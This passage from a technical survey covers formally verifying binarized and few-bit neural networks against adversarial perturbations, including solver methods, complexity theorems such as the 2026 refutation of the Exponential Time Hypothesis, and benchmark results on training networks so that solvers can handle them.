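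They also work through the network layer by layer before the main search, looking for neurons that no permitted perturbation can switch. Their main tests limit the total change over all pixels, with turning one black pixel white counting as 1 unit. With weights of −1, 0 or +1, a total change of 4 units can move a first-layer sum by at most 4. If the sum is 12 above its threshold on the original image, the neuron's output must stay 1, and the program can treat it as a constant. These constants narrow the possible sums in the next layer, which may fix more neurons there.

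Their most effective addition is a set of constraints on pairs of neurons. For example, if one neuron computes "a or b" and another computes "not a and not b", they can never both output 1, but the relaxation allows a = b = 0.5 with outputs of 1 and 0.5. The constraint h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1 on the two outputs rules this out. To find such pairs, the method fixes one neuron as on and computes the largest sum the other can then reach. Each check is a small integer program over a single layer, with no big-M constraints.

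The tests covered nine MNIST networks with two to four hidden layers, the largest with 1,100 hidden neurons and an error rate of 2.3%. Each method had a one-hour limit per problem. The times and subproblem counts below are geometric means.

| Program | Time (seconds) | Solved, out of 445 | Subproblems searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| One program for all classes | 211.7 | 376 | 9,228 |
| With earlier single-neuron constraints | 258.9 | 370 | 9,501 |
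| With fixed neurons | 40.6 | 388 | 78 |
| With fixed neurons and pair constraints | 25.5 | 431 | 7 |

The single-neuron constraints, which come from earlier work by Han and Gómez, describe one neuron as exactly as linear constraints can, but they did not help. The relaxation seems to lack information about how neurons depend on each other.

The gains were largest on the deepest networks. On the largest one, the nine-problem method verified an average total change of 0.64, the single program 2.17, and the full method 3.88. A total change of 3.88 is less than turning four of the 784 pixels from black to white. When the limit applied to each pixel separately, the full method reached 0.032, or about 8 of 255 grey levels, on a network with 400 hidden neurons, compared with 0.026 for the single program alone.

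Yang, Đurašinović and colleagues replace the linear relaxation with a semidefinite one. They describe each neuron with quadratic conditions, requiring that its output f satisfy f² = 1 and that f times the neuron's input sum be at least zero. The relaxation has a variable for every relevant product of two values and requires the matrix of these products to be positive semidefinite, as any matrix of actual products is. This retains some information about pairs of values that a linear relaxation discards. The plain version can be weaker than the linear relaxation, but adding redundant conditions, which hold for any values of −1 or +1, makes it provably at least as tight.

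They tested it on 100 digits and two networks with two hidden layers of 500 neurons each. On the sparser network, with changes of up to one grey level per pixel, the linear relaxation proved 1 image robust and the semidefinite one proved 21, in about 11 seconds each. An exact MILP search with a ten-minute limit proved 50 and found counterexamples for 15 more, taking 252 seconds on average. The semidefinite method did better on large perturbations measured by Euclidean distance. At the largest distance tested on this network, it proved 13 images robust in 34 seconds each, and the exact search proved 6 in 556 seconds. The semidefinite method is incomplete on its own, but Yang, Đurašinović and colleagues suggest using its bounds inside a branch-and-bound solver, where they could cut off branches that linear bounds leave open.

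### Sign activations in Reluplex

Reluplex is an SMT procedure for full-precision ReLU networks. It keeps a tentative value for every neuron and repairs violated constraints one at a time. *An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks* (Amir, Wu and colleagues, 2020) extended it to sign activations by giving each sign neuron two variables, b for its sum and f for its output.

In one example, the constraints are b = 0.5(x₁ − x₂ + 1), f = sign(b) and an output of 2f, and the task is to find an input that keeps the output at or below 5. The procedure first satisfies only the linear constraints, for instance with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, b = 1, f = −1 and an output of −2. Since b is positive, the procedure changes f to +1. It then changes the output to 2 so that it equals 2f again. All constraints now hold, so x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 is a solution. If the repairs keep undoing each other, the procedure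 splits the problem into one case with b ≥ 0 and f = 1 and another with b < 0 and f = −1. The sign constraint is linear in each case. Because the procedure treats every constraint separately, ReLU, max-pooling and sign layers can appear in the same network.

Every split can double the work, so the solver first tries to determine signs by computing bounds. In another of the paper's examples, an input x between −1 and 1 feeds two sign neurons with sums 3x + 1 and −4x + 2, and the network adds their outputs. Plain bound propagation cannot determine either sign and gives a lower bound of −2 on the network's output. A linear program with the trapezoid for each neuron raises the bound to −8/9. Since the output can only be −2, 0 or 2, this proves that it is never negative.

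Amir and colleagues tested a digit classifier with six binary blocks, four of 50 neurons and two of 10. They left out the first block's sign step to improve accuracy, which still reached only 90%. With eight processor cores and a limit of 5,000 seconds, the solver settled 458 of 500 robustness queries. The choice of splits mattered most. The solver reached 458 by splitting on early neurons whose possible sums were spread evenly around zero, but settled only 218 when it repeatedly halved the input range instead. Half of the queries, however, allowed each pixel to change by 1 or more on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker can then substitute any image, so a counterexample was certain to exist.

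The paper's other network was a small XNOR-Net, which combines binary convolutions with ordinary layers. It had two convolutional blocks, with three and two filters, and classified 71% of clothing images correctly. The solver settled 203 of 300 queries within two hours each. The 138 proofs of robustness took an average of 9 seconds each, and the 65 counterexamples took about 22 minutes each. According to the paper, nobody had formally verified an XNOR-Net before. This one is far too small and inaccurate for practical use.

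### Few-bit networks as bit-vectors

Few-bit networks are much more common in products than binarized ones. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2021) gives the example of Tesla's driver-assistance hardware, designed mainly for 8-bit networks. Such a network stores real numbers as integers with an agreed scale. With two fractional bits, the scale is 4, so 1.5 is stored as 6 and −0.75 as −3.

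A neuron with these two weights and inputs of 1.25 and 0.75, stored as 5 and 3, computes 6 × 5 − 3 × 3 = 21. Multiplying two scaled numbers applies the scale twice, so the chip shifts the result two bits to the right, which divides it by 4 and discards the remainder. This gives 5, which represents 1.25, while exact arithmetic would give 1.3125. The neuron then adds its bias and clamps the result to the range from zero to a cap.

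Bit-vector SMT describes these steps exactly. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) defines bit-vector variables as strings of a fixed number of bits. The solver's addition, multiplication, shift and comparison operations match those of the hardware. If simpler methods fail, the solver translates these operations into Boolean circuits for a SAT solver, which is called bit-blasting.

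In *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* (2020), Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner used this approach to build the first complete verifier for few-bit networks. A chip adds a neuron's products one after another, so 784 inputs need a chain of 783 additions. They regrouped the sum as a balanced tree, adding pairs, then pairs of pairs, so that no term passes through more than ten additions. Regrouping leaves the sum unchanged, but it cut the median solving time on a 6-bit network from 3 hours 25 minutes to 18 minutes. Three other bit-vector solvers ran out of time or memory even at 6 bits.

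They also showed why a proof about one precision does not carry over to another. The number 5/16 rounds to 1/2, 1/4 and 3/8 at one, two and three fractional bits, so a classifier with a cut-off at 0.3 would answer yes, no and yes. The same happened in their trained networks, where some images were robust at 7 bits but open to attack at 9 and 10.

### The price of another bit

The network in these tests had 890 neurons, including its 784 inputs. Giacobbe and colleagues checked digits with changes of one or two grey levels per pixel and allowed up to 16 hours for each query. The accuracy figures are for the 244 images with a result at every precision.

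| Bits per value | Median solving time | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 18 min | 73.4% | 69.7% |
| 7 | 1 h 29 min | 91.8% | 86.5% |
| 8 | 3 h 41 min | 92.2% | 88.9% |
| 9 | 5 h 34 min | 94.3% | 91.4% |
| 10 | 8 h 58 min | 95.5% | 91.4% |

Adding four bits multiplied the time by 30, so each bit slightly more than doubled it on average. Going from 6 to 7 bits multiplied the time by five but also produced most of the accuracy gain. A convolutional network with 2,238 neurons took a median of 3 hours 39 minutes at 6 bits, and every query timed out at 7 or more bits.

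Proofs about the real-valued network were a poor substitute for checking the 6-bit network directly. They gave the wrong verdict on 28% of images, although the 6-bit network probably misclassified many of these. At 10 bits, the share was 0.8%. Lower precision also increased the effect gender could have in a network that predicts students' mathematics scores out of 100. Giacobbe and colleagues gave two copies of the network the same student with only the gender changed and searched for the largest gap between their predictions. It was 15 points at 10 bits and 22 at 6, but the average error did not reveal this change, staying between 4.1 and 4.6.

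Part of the cost comes from the size of the formula. Multiplying two k-bit numbers can produce 2k bits, and adding n products takes about log₂ n more, so a safe width for the sum is

2k + log₂ n + 1

With 784 inputs, such a sum needs 23 bits in a 6-bit network and 27 in an 8-bit one. Each extra bit per value adds two bits to every sum, can add another shifted copy of the input to every multiplication, and doubles the number of values a neuron can output.

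Henzinger and colleagues proved that verifying few-bit networks is PSPACE-hard for a certain class of specifications. They also found three ways to simplify the formulas without changing the network's function.

- **Remove idle clamps.** Bound propagation first finds a range for every sum. If a rounded sum lies between 5 and 40 and the cap is 63, the clamp never acts, so the formula can leave it out. If the sum is always negative, the output is the constant 0.
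- **Use narrower variables.** A sum between −100 and 100 needs 8 bits, not 23.
- **Reuse products.** If the formula already contains 3x, it can obtain 6x by shifting 3x one place to the left.

The experiments in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) used a 6-bit digit classifier with 52,650 parameters. The median solving time fell from 8,803 seconds with Giacobbe and colleagues' method to 5 seconds with the new one. Part of this gain came from a newer SAT solver inside the bit-vector solver, which alone reduced the old method's median to 2,798 seconds. These medians exclude queries that timed out, so they understate the improvement. For changes of up to four grey levels, the old method with the newer SAT solver solved 1% of the queries, while the new method solved 56%.

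Nearly all of the gain came from simplifying the clamps, which removes decisions from the formula. With every technique switched on, the solver settled 318 queries. It settled 316 without reusing products, 315 without narrower variables, and only 88 without simplifying the clamps. Henzinger and colleagues suspect the two less useful techniques create extra links between variables, which hinder the quick local search that the solver tries before bit-blasting.

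Integer programs can express the same rounding without bit-blasting. If y is the sum s shifted right by two places, then y is the only whole number with 4y ≤ s ≤ 4y + 3. For s = 21, that gives y = 5. *QVIP* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) uses integer linear programming to verify few-bit networks. *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) does too, and adds bound propagation and a gradient-based search for counterexamples. Huang, Wu and colleagues report better speed and scaling than the previous best methods on image networks quantized with PyTorch.

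## Theorems on how hard verification is

Every exact method described so far can take exponential time on some networks. Complexity theory studies how the time or memory needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, and its theorems are why researchers don't expect any exact method to be fast on every network. These theorems apply to the hardest network to verify at each size, so they don't rule out fast verification of other networks.

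### From 3-SAT to a network

A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has evidence that a program can check in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the input's size. Deciding whether a counterexample exists is usually in NP, because a program can check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it. NP-complete problems are the NP-hard problems that are also in NP. The standard example is 3-SAT, the satisfiability problem for formulas with three literals in each clause. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for 3-SAT or proved that none exists, and whether one exists is the open question of P versus NP.

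The 2017 paper that introduced Reluplex proved that the search for counterexamples in ReLU networks is NP-complete if the conditions on inputs and outputs are linear inequalities. According to Henzinger and colleagues, the proof of hardness turns 3-SAT formulas into networks. One way to do this uses an input for each variable and a neuron for each clause. Take the formula

(x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ ¬x₃) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ x₃)

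The inputs are real numbers between 0 and 1, and the clause neurons are

h₁ = ReLU(x₃ − x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − 1)

The left clause fails only at (0, 0, 1), where h₁ is 1. The right clause fails only at (1, 1, 0), where h₂ is 1. On all other inputs of 0s and 1s, both neurons output 0.

Fractions are a problem, because setting every input to 1/2 makes every clause neuron zero, whatever the formula. The network therefore also computes, for each variable,

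ReLU(xᵢ) − ReLU(2xᵢ − 1)

For each variable xᵢ, the network computes a term that equals xᵢ up to 1/2 and 1 − xᵢ above it, so the term is zero only when xᵢ is 0 or 1. The network's output is the sum of these terms and the clause neurons. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the input satisfies the formula. The property "the output is always above zero" therefore holds only if the formula is unsatisfiable. A formula with n variables and m clauses needs just 2n + m neurons, so a fast verifier would also be a fast 3-SAT solver. The benchmark in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) includes ReLU networks based on SAT because their correct verdicts follow from the construction.

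Threshold neurons express the same formula more directly. With one-bit inputs, the network is

h₁ = 1 when x₁ + x₂ + ¬x₃ ≥ 1

h₂ = 1 when ¬x₁ + ¬x₂ + x₃ ≥ 1

y = 1 when h₁ + h₂ ≥ 2

A larger formula needs one neuron per clause and one output neuron, with weights of 0 for variables that a clause does not mention. The inputs are already binary, so no extra neurons are needed to exclude fractions. Deciding whether y can be 1 is the original 3-SAT problem. A logic-gate network can express the same problem with OR and AND gates. Making a network discrete therefore does not make verification easy in the worst case.

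A small perturbation limit can make verification tractable. If an attacker may flip at most two of 784 one-bit pixels, a verifier can check all 307,721 permitted images. For any fixed number of flips, the number of permitted images is polynomial in the number of pixels, although five flips already allow about 2.4 trillion. The hardness proof requires a limit that grows with the size of the input.

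NP-completeness also affects how easily each verdict can be proved. A counterexample is short and easy to check, but no known form of evidence is always short when no counterexample exists. Most complexity theorists believe there is no such form, which would mean that some robust networks have no short proof of robustness in any format.

### Truth tables inside wide numbers

Henzinger and colleagues' PSPACE-hardness theorem for few-bit networks is stronger. It means that verification is at least as hard as every problem that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains NP and is probably larger. Its standard hard problem is to decide whether a formula with "for every" and "there is" is true, for example

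for every x there is a y such that (x ∨ y) ∧ (¬x ∨ ¬y)

This one is true because y can always be the opposite of x.

The proof stores each truth table as a single number. Over the two cases x = 0 and x = 1, the table for x is 01 and the table for y is 10. Applying the formula to each bit position gives 01 ∨ 10 = 11 for the left part and 10 ∨ 01 = 11 for the right part, so the result is 11. Each position represents one case, so a result of all ones means that the choice of y works in every case. The network outputs a fixed table for each "for every" variable and turns an input into a table for each "there is" variable. The property then compares the result with a number made entirely of ones. An input that passes this comparison contains the tables that make the formula true.

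With k "for every" variables, each table has 2ᵏ bits. The problem statement stays short only because it gives the width of each number in binary. For example, a width of 1,048,576 bits takes 21 binary digits. This convention causes the jump in difficulty. A single input can be exponentially longer than the problem statement, so even writing down a counterexample may take exponential time, and the usual argument for membership in NP fails. The bitwise property language is also necessary, because it lets one short expression check all 2ᵏ cases. With that language alone, however, the problem is only NP-complete. The network adds the extra difficulty because its arithmetic can link distant bit positions.

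Henzinger and colleagues think the theorem partly explains why tools for few-bit networks lag behind those for full-precision ones. This seems doubtful for the networks people use. If every number has 8 bits, a counterexample is short and easy to check, so the problem is back in NP. Henzinger and colleagues also acknowledge that their property language can express more than the linear inequalities in most specifications.

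### Counting solutions

Counting counterexamples is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists, because the count is zero exactly when there are none. A search can stop at the first counterexample, but counting requires accounting for all of them. For example, the two-clause threshold network outputs 1 on six of its eight inputs. The input (1, 1, 1) is enough to prove that the network can output 1, but no single input is enough to prove that it does so on exactly six.

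Counting the solutions of a formula can be much harder than deciding whether one exists. Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, notes that 2-SAT, with at most two literals per clause, can be decided in polynomial time. If no variable is negated, the decision is trivial, since setting everything to true satisfies the formula. But counting the solutions of even (a ∨ b) ∧ (b ∨ c) requires two cases: four solutions have b true and one has b false. With thousands of overlapping clauses, the cases multiply, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for counting the solutions. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, use a conversion that gets the solution count of a 3-SAT formula by subtracting one 2-SAT count from another, so a fast method for counting 2-SAT solutions would also give a fast method for 3-SAT. A binarized network can compute a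 2-SAT formula with neurons that each read two inputs. Finding an input that triggers a certain output may then be trivial, while computing the share of inputs that trigger it may be infeasible.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

NP-completeness does not imply any particular running time. Trying every assignment takes about 2ⁿ steps for n variables, and Cook describes a 1985 algorithm by Monien and Speckenmeyer that reduces the base from 2 to about 1.618. In 1999, Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed a limit on such improvements, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). Under this hypothesis, there is a constant c above zero such that every 3-SAT algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. Under a stronger version, SETH, the best possible base gets arbitrarily close to 2 as clauses get longer. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard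 of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016) that nobody could be completely confident in SETH, but that it was unlikely to be disproved soon.

In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted ETH, and SETH fell with it. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), also by Fortnow, gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm, apart from a polynomial factor, as

2^O(n log log n / √log n)

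The fraction log log n / √log n shrinks toward zero, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for any fixed c. It shrinks very slowly. With base-2 logarithms and the hidden constant set to 1, it is about 1.05 for a thousand variables, 0.66 for 2¹⁰⁰ variables and 0.13 for 2^10,000. The algorithm also counts solutions, as does the one in Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). An internal Claude model found the core of Anthropic's algorithm without human input. Both companies checked their results in the proof language Lean. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an 18-page elementary proof, which Cook (2026) describes in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

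Claims that SAT solvers must take exponential time can therefore no longer rely on ETH. P versus NP remains open, since the new running time is still far above polynomial. Many results in other areas also assumed ETH, and Fortnow stresses that their conclusions may still be true. For instance, the algorithm gives no new result for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

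Extra variables are a problem for verification too. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) gives the example of graph problems whose natural encodings need on the order of n log n variables, so the new bound is no longer subexponential in n. The problem is worse for binarized networks. For a layer of 100 neurons that each read 784 one-bit pixels, trying every image takes 2⁷⁸⁴ runs of the network. Even the most compact encoding of the counts, Sinz's parallel counter, adds more than 150,000 variables. With the hidden constant again set to 1, the new algorithm's exponent would also be about 150,000.

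Brunner and colleagues propose returning to an older and weaker assumption, the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990. It states that no algorithm solves every formula of length L in 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps, for any ε above zero. This hypothesis is also unproven, but the new algorithms do not contradict it, and many lower bounds based on ETH still hold under it with slightly smaller exponents. Their method also applies to the threshold network above, which has one input per variable and one neuron per clause, plus an output. If the hypothesis is true, no algorithm can verify every binarized network with a total of s inputs and neurons in about 2^(s^0.99) steps.

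### Practical sizes

There is no evidence that the new algorithms help on any formula a computer could store. *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (Szeider) calculates how large a formula must be before OpenAI's two versions stop being exhaustive search. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) estimates how large it must be before Anthropic's algorithm overtakes the best known ones, and then improves the algorithm.

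| Algorithm | Compared with | No gain below about |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, main version | Exhaustive search | 2^(10¹⁰) variables |
| OpenAI, faster version | Exhaustive search | 2^131,071 variables and clauses |
| Anthropic, equal numbers of clauses and variables | Best known algorithms | 2^33,858 clauses |
| The same, with Majdoddin's improvements | Best known algorithms | 2^420 clauses |
| Anthropic, any 3-SAT formula, with Majdoddin's improvements | Best known algorithms | 2^(8.6 × 10⁹) variables |

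The universe has roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, or about 2²⁶⁶, so even the smallest of these sizes is physically impossible.

Better engineering won't close the gap. Anthropic's algorithm turns the formula into a network of linked tables and contracts them recursively into a single number. Each level of the recursion squares the number of tables it can handle and divides the exponent by about √2, so halving the exponent takes two levels and raises the number of tables to its fourth power. Majdoddin proved that, counting only the main term of the running time, no algorithm in a class that contains this recursion can gain on general 3-SAT below about 2^6,000 variables. A different kind of algorithm might close the gap, but nobody has one.

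### Trained networks are not worst cases

In *Galactus the Devourer*, Recht (2026) traces the worst-case view of efficiency to a 1965 paper by Jack Edmonds, who warned against applying it rigidly. One of Edmonds's examples was the simplex method for linear programs, which worked well although its theoretical efficiency was an open question. Similarly, Fortnow observes in Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) that current tools often solve practical cases of NP-complete problems such as satisfiability and mixed-integer programming, so NP-completeness is now a reason to try other approaches rather than to give up.

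Manino and colleagues report that the best verifiers can prove robustness for some full-precision networks with more than a million neurons, while bit-exact methods have timed out on few-bit networks with a few thousand neurons. Both problems are NP-complete when the number of bits is fixed, so the complexity class does not explain the difference. It also does not explain why simplifying the clamps in a 6-bit network's formula could cut solving time from hours to seconds.

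Worst-case theorems don't account for the structure of trained networks. If a small perturbation can switch only u of a binarized network's neurons, the solver has at most 2ᵘ patterns of neuron outputs to consider, however large the network is. This bound is 1,024 patterns for u = 10 but too large to be useful for u = 200. Even then, the solver may still finish at once if a few guesses lead to a contradiction.

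Some small, regular formulas are hard for one kind of solver but easy for another. In 1985, Armin Haken proved that the kind of reasoning behind clause learning needs exponentially many steps to show that n + 1 pigeons cannot each have their own hole when there are only n holes. This theorem holds whether or not ETH is true, because it concerns one method of proof rather than all algorithms. A solver that reasons with counts can prove the same fact in a few steps by adding up the constraints. No known theorem lets researchers predict from a trained network's weights whether its formula will be hard for a given solver, so they have to run the solver to find out.

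## Solver experiments on trained binarized networks

Between 2017 and 2020, researchers ran solvers on trained binarized networks to see how hard the formulas are to solve in practice. In that time, the largest network tested grew from 500 hidden neurons to about 48,000, while the solving time per query fell from about a minute to a few milliseconds. Most of this progress came from training the networks differently, though better solvers also helped.

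### The first tests

In 2017, Narodytska and colleagues trained digit classifiers with four hidden layers of 200, 100, 100 and 100 neurons, or about 198,000 weights. They used three sets of images, and accuracy was 95.7% on MNIST, 71% on a version with rotated digits and 70% on a version with patches of photographs behind the digits. The networks first turned each grey pixel into a single bit, which lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

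They took 200 correctly classified images from each set and asked whether changing every pixel by up to 1, 3 or 5 grey levels could alter the predicted class. To save time, the solver first tried changes to the half of the pixels with the most influence on the output, and searched all pixels only if that failed. The formulas had 1.4 million variables and 5 million clauses on average. The table shows how many queries each method settled within five minutes.

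| Images | Largest change in grey levels | One-piece SAT formula | Layer-by-layer SAT search | Integer program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 180 | 171 | 130 |
| MNIST | 5 | 191 | 188 | 165 |
| Rotated digits | 1 | 179 | 197 | 125 |
| Rotated digits | 5 | 196 | 198 | 170 |
| Photographic backgrounds | 1 | 191 | 191 | 143 |
| Photographic backgrounds | 5 | 104 | 116 | 70 |

On MNIST, the one-piece formula took about 78 seconds per settled query and the layer-by-layer search about 35.

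A settled query may be a proof or a counterexample, and the share of counterexamples rose sharply with larger perturbations. With photographic backgrounds and a change of one grey level, the one-piece formula produced 138 proofs and 53 counterexamples. At five grey levels, it produced 3 proofs and 101 counterexamples, and 96 queries ran out of time. The paper does not give this breakdown for the other two sets, where the high totals of settled queries may be mostly counterexamples.

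Cheng and colleagues tested larger networks on a different property. They asked whether any input at all could make a network give high scores to two classes at once. Their solver ran 16 threads on a machine with 250 gigabytes of memory, with a limit of 90 minutes. These are some of the results, with and without shared counts:

| Network | Score required for both classes | Result | Plain encoding | With shared counts |
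|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 3 × 100 neurons | 30% | Input found | 2 min 20 s | 57 s |
| Digits, 3 × 100 neurons | 60% | Input found | Over 90 min | 10 min 50 s |
| Digits, 3 × 100 neurons | 90% | Proved impossible | 2 min 5 s | 1 min |
| Traffic signs, 3 × 500 neurons | 40% | Input found | 10 min 48 s | 4 min 19 s |
| Traffic signs, 3 × 500 neurons | 60% | Unknown | Over 90 min | Over 90 min |
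| Traffic signs, 3 × 500 neurons | 95% | Proved impossible | 31 min 25 s | 41 min 9 s |
| Traffic signs, 3 × 1,000 neurons | 40% | Input found | Out of memory | 9 min 35 s |

With shared counts, the solver finished each of the four queries on the largest network in under ten minutes, while the plain encoding ran out of memory on all of them. The solver found an input in all four cases, so the experiment produced no proofs for a network of that size. The queries may also have been easy. The scores seem to be the share of a class's weights that match the last hidden layer's outputs, and two unrelated bit patterns match in about half their positions, so 40% is a low requirement. On the network with 500 neurons per layer, sharing counts slowed down the only proof.

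Cheng and colleagues suspect that the 60% query was hard because it lies close to the score at which the answer changes from "possible" to "impossible". Far from that score, the solver quickly finds either an input or a contradiction.

### Networks designed for solvers

In an ordinary binarized network, no weight is zero, so every neuron uses all of its inputs. In *In Search for a SAT-friendly Binarized Neural Network Architecture*, Narodytska, Zhang and colleagues (2020) looked for ways to train networks that are easier for solvers to handle without losing accuracy. They point out that such dense neurons make the formula large. Solvers also infer little about a neuron whose output is still unknown. For example, if y is true when at least two of x₁, ¬x₂ and x₃ are true, knowing only x₁ doesn't determine y or the other inputs.

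To make the neurons sparse, they set a weight to zero during training whenever its stored value was within 0.03 or 0.04 of zero. In some networks they also penalized the size of the stored values, which pushed more of them into that range. To reduce the number of unknown outputs, they used bound propagation during training to find a lower limit l and an upper limit u on each neuron's sum, and added the term

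−tanh(1 + l·u)

to the error. If a sum must lie between 2 and 6, the term is close to −1, its lowest value. If it can range from −3 to 3, the term is close to +1. Training therefore favours stable neurons, whose sums cannot change sign, and the formula can treat their outputs as constants. About 40% of the neurons became stable on average.

The test network had hidden layers of 500, 300, 200 and 100 neurons and 623,000 weights, about three times as many as in 2017. The figures below are for MNIST, and the formula sizes are for changes of up to five grey levels.

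| Training | Accuracy | Non-zero weights | Variables in formula | Clauses in formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.5% | 623,000 | – | – |
| Sparse | 96.4% | 32,000 | 63,000 | 224,000 |
| Sparse and stable | 95.9% | 32,000 | 42,000 | 146,000 |
| Sparse, with size penalty | 96.0% | 20,000 | 8,000 | 20,000 |
| Sparse and stable, with size penalty | 95.2% | 20,000 | 11,000 | 33,000 |

Most queries on the ordinary network failed because either writing the formula took more than 10 gigabytes of memory or the solver ran out of time. With the sparse networks, the solver settled at least 95% of queries within 100 seconds in all but one of the test settings, which allowed changes of up to 20 grey levels. Stability made the solver three to six times faster.

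Sparsity barely reduced accuracy on MNIST and raised it on two harder sets of images. On the set with photographic backgrounds, accuracy rose from 74.3% to between 78.2% and 80%. But a network can become easier to verify and less robust at the same time. On MNIST with a change of five grey levels, the solver found counterexamples for 13 of 100 images in the sparse network with the size penalty, and for 43 after stability training.

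An integer programming solver also benefited from sparsity and stability, but it settled fewer queries than the SAT solver. The integer programming solver was slowest at medium perturbations on two of the three image sets. This fits Cheng and colleagues' suspicion about borderline queries, although the SAT solver did not show this pattern. Narodytska and colleagues report an overall improvement of 10 to 20 times over earlier work, but the comparison involves different networks as well as different methods.

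### A faster solver

Jia and Rinard changed both the solver and the training. They first tested MiniSatCS, their solver with native support for counts, on a digit-classification network. The network had the same layer sizes as the 2020 one, with 18,000 non-zero weights and 97.1% accuracy. In this test, MiniSatCS outperformed MiniSat, the unmodified solver, by a factor of more than a hundred.

MiniSatCS had a shorter mean solving time than every rival solver on every network tested, by a factor of between 1.35 and 5,105. The closest rival was the pseudo-Boolean solver RoundingSat. On a small CIFAR-10 network, MiniSatCS averaged 0.27 seconds, RoundingSat 0.36 and unmodified MiniSat 327. Most of the gain on that network probably came from keeping the counts whole, which both MiniSatCS and RoundingSat do.

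Jia and Rinard's main experiments used two convolutional networks. The small one has two convolutional layers followed by a layer of 100 neurons, and the large one has four convolutional layers followed by two layers of 512 neurons. For digit images, these layer sizes imply about 4,800 neurons and 166,000 weights in the small network, and about 48,000 neurons and 2 million weights in the large one. They trained each version once. When comparing training methods, they measured solving times on 40 random test images with a one-hour limit.

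### Balanced sparsity

Jia and Rinard found that setting all weights near zero to zero, as in the 2020 work, thins out a convolutional network unevenly. It removes most weights from the big fully connected layer and few from the convolutional ones. Their alternative, BinMask, gives each weight w a second trainable number m, and the network uses

sign(w) × (sign(m) + 1) / 2

The result is 0 if m is negative, and otherwise +1 or −1 according to the sign of w. Every m starts out positive, so the network starts dense. A penalty then pulls the positive values towards zero, and the less useful weights drop out. Because w no longer determines whether a weight stays, training can adjust the weight's sign and presence separately.

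On the small digit network, the older method set 81% of all weights to zero and BinMask set 84%. The fully connected layer contains about 94% of the weights, so these similar totals hide large differences in the other layers. The numbers of remaining inputs below are calculated from the layer sizes and the published shares of zeros.

| Layer | Inputs per neuron | Left by older method | Left by BinMask |
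|---|---|---|---|
| First convolutional | 16 | 13 | 1.4 |
| Second convolutional | 256 | 154 | 26 |
| Fully connected | 1,568 | 251 | 267 |
| Output | 100 | 64 | 8 |

The mean solving time fell from 756 seconds to 0.002 seconds, while accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 97.4%. Convolutional layers matter so much because they reuse their weights across the image, so removing one weight from the first layer shortens the counts of 196 neurons. Removing one from the fully connected layer shortens the count of only one neuron.

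The mean exaggerates the typical speedup. Six of the 40 queries on the older network reached the one-hour limit, and they account for 540 seconds of its 756-second mean. The median fell from 4.3 seconds to 0.002, still a factor of about 2,000. The solver proved about half of the images robust in the BinMask network but none in the older one, where it found a counterexample for every correctly classified image whose query it settled.

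BinMask did not help with the large digit network. Without robustness training, about 70% of queries timed out with both BinMask and the older method. BinMask balanced the layers better, but the neurons still had high thresholds, averaging 119 with BinMask and 115 with the older method.

### Lower thresholds and their cost

The second change to training was a penalty on high thresholds. Jia and Rinard write each neuron in the form "at most b of n literals are true" and add

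η · max(b − 5, 0)

to the training error for each neuron, where η sets the strength of the penalty. If η is 0.0001, a neuron with b = 105 adds 0.01, and one with b = 5 or less adds nothing.

When b is low, the solver can determine a neuron's output earlier in the search and guess it more easily. Suppose a neuron has 20 literals, each independently true half of the time. If b is 10, "at most b are true" holds in 59% of cases, so the solver can't guess the output reliably. If b is 3, it holds in only about one case in 776, so a guess of "false" is nearly always right.

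The large networks in the next table used BinMask and adversarial training, in which an attack alters the training images and the network learns to classify the altered versions. The solver checked changes to each pixel of up to 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, where pixel values range from 0 to 1.

| Penalty strength η | MNIST mean solving time | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 mean solving time | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 certified accuracy |
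|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,443 s | 98.9% | 206 s | 53.9% | – |
| 0.00001 | 32.8 s | 97.4% | 0.010 s | 40.8% | 19.3% |
| 0.0001 | 0.009 s | 97.0% | 0.009 s | 38.8% | 18.8% |
| 0.0005 | 0.005 s | 96.3% | 0.009 s | 35.2% | 20.1% |

On MNIST, the strongest penalty reduced the mean threshold from 148 to 2.7 and the mean solving time from 2,443 seconds to 0.005. It also lowered accuracy by 2.6 percentage points. The true speedup is larger, because 65% of the queries without a penalty hit the one-hour limit.

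The trade-off was much worse on CIFAR-10, where accuracy fell from 53.9% to 35.2%. The weakest penalty produced nearly all of the speedup. Moving from the weakest to the strongest lowered accuracy by another 5.6 percentage points, barely changed the speed, and raised certified accuracy by less than one point. The original mean of 206 seconds was also due mostly to two images that timed out, and the median was only 0.05 seconds.

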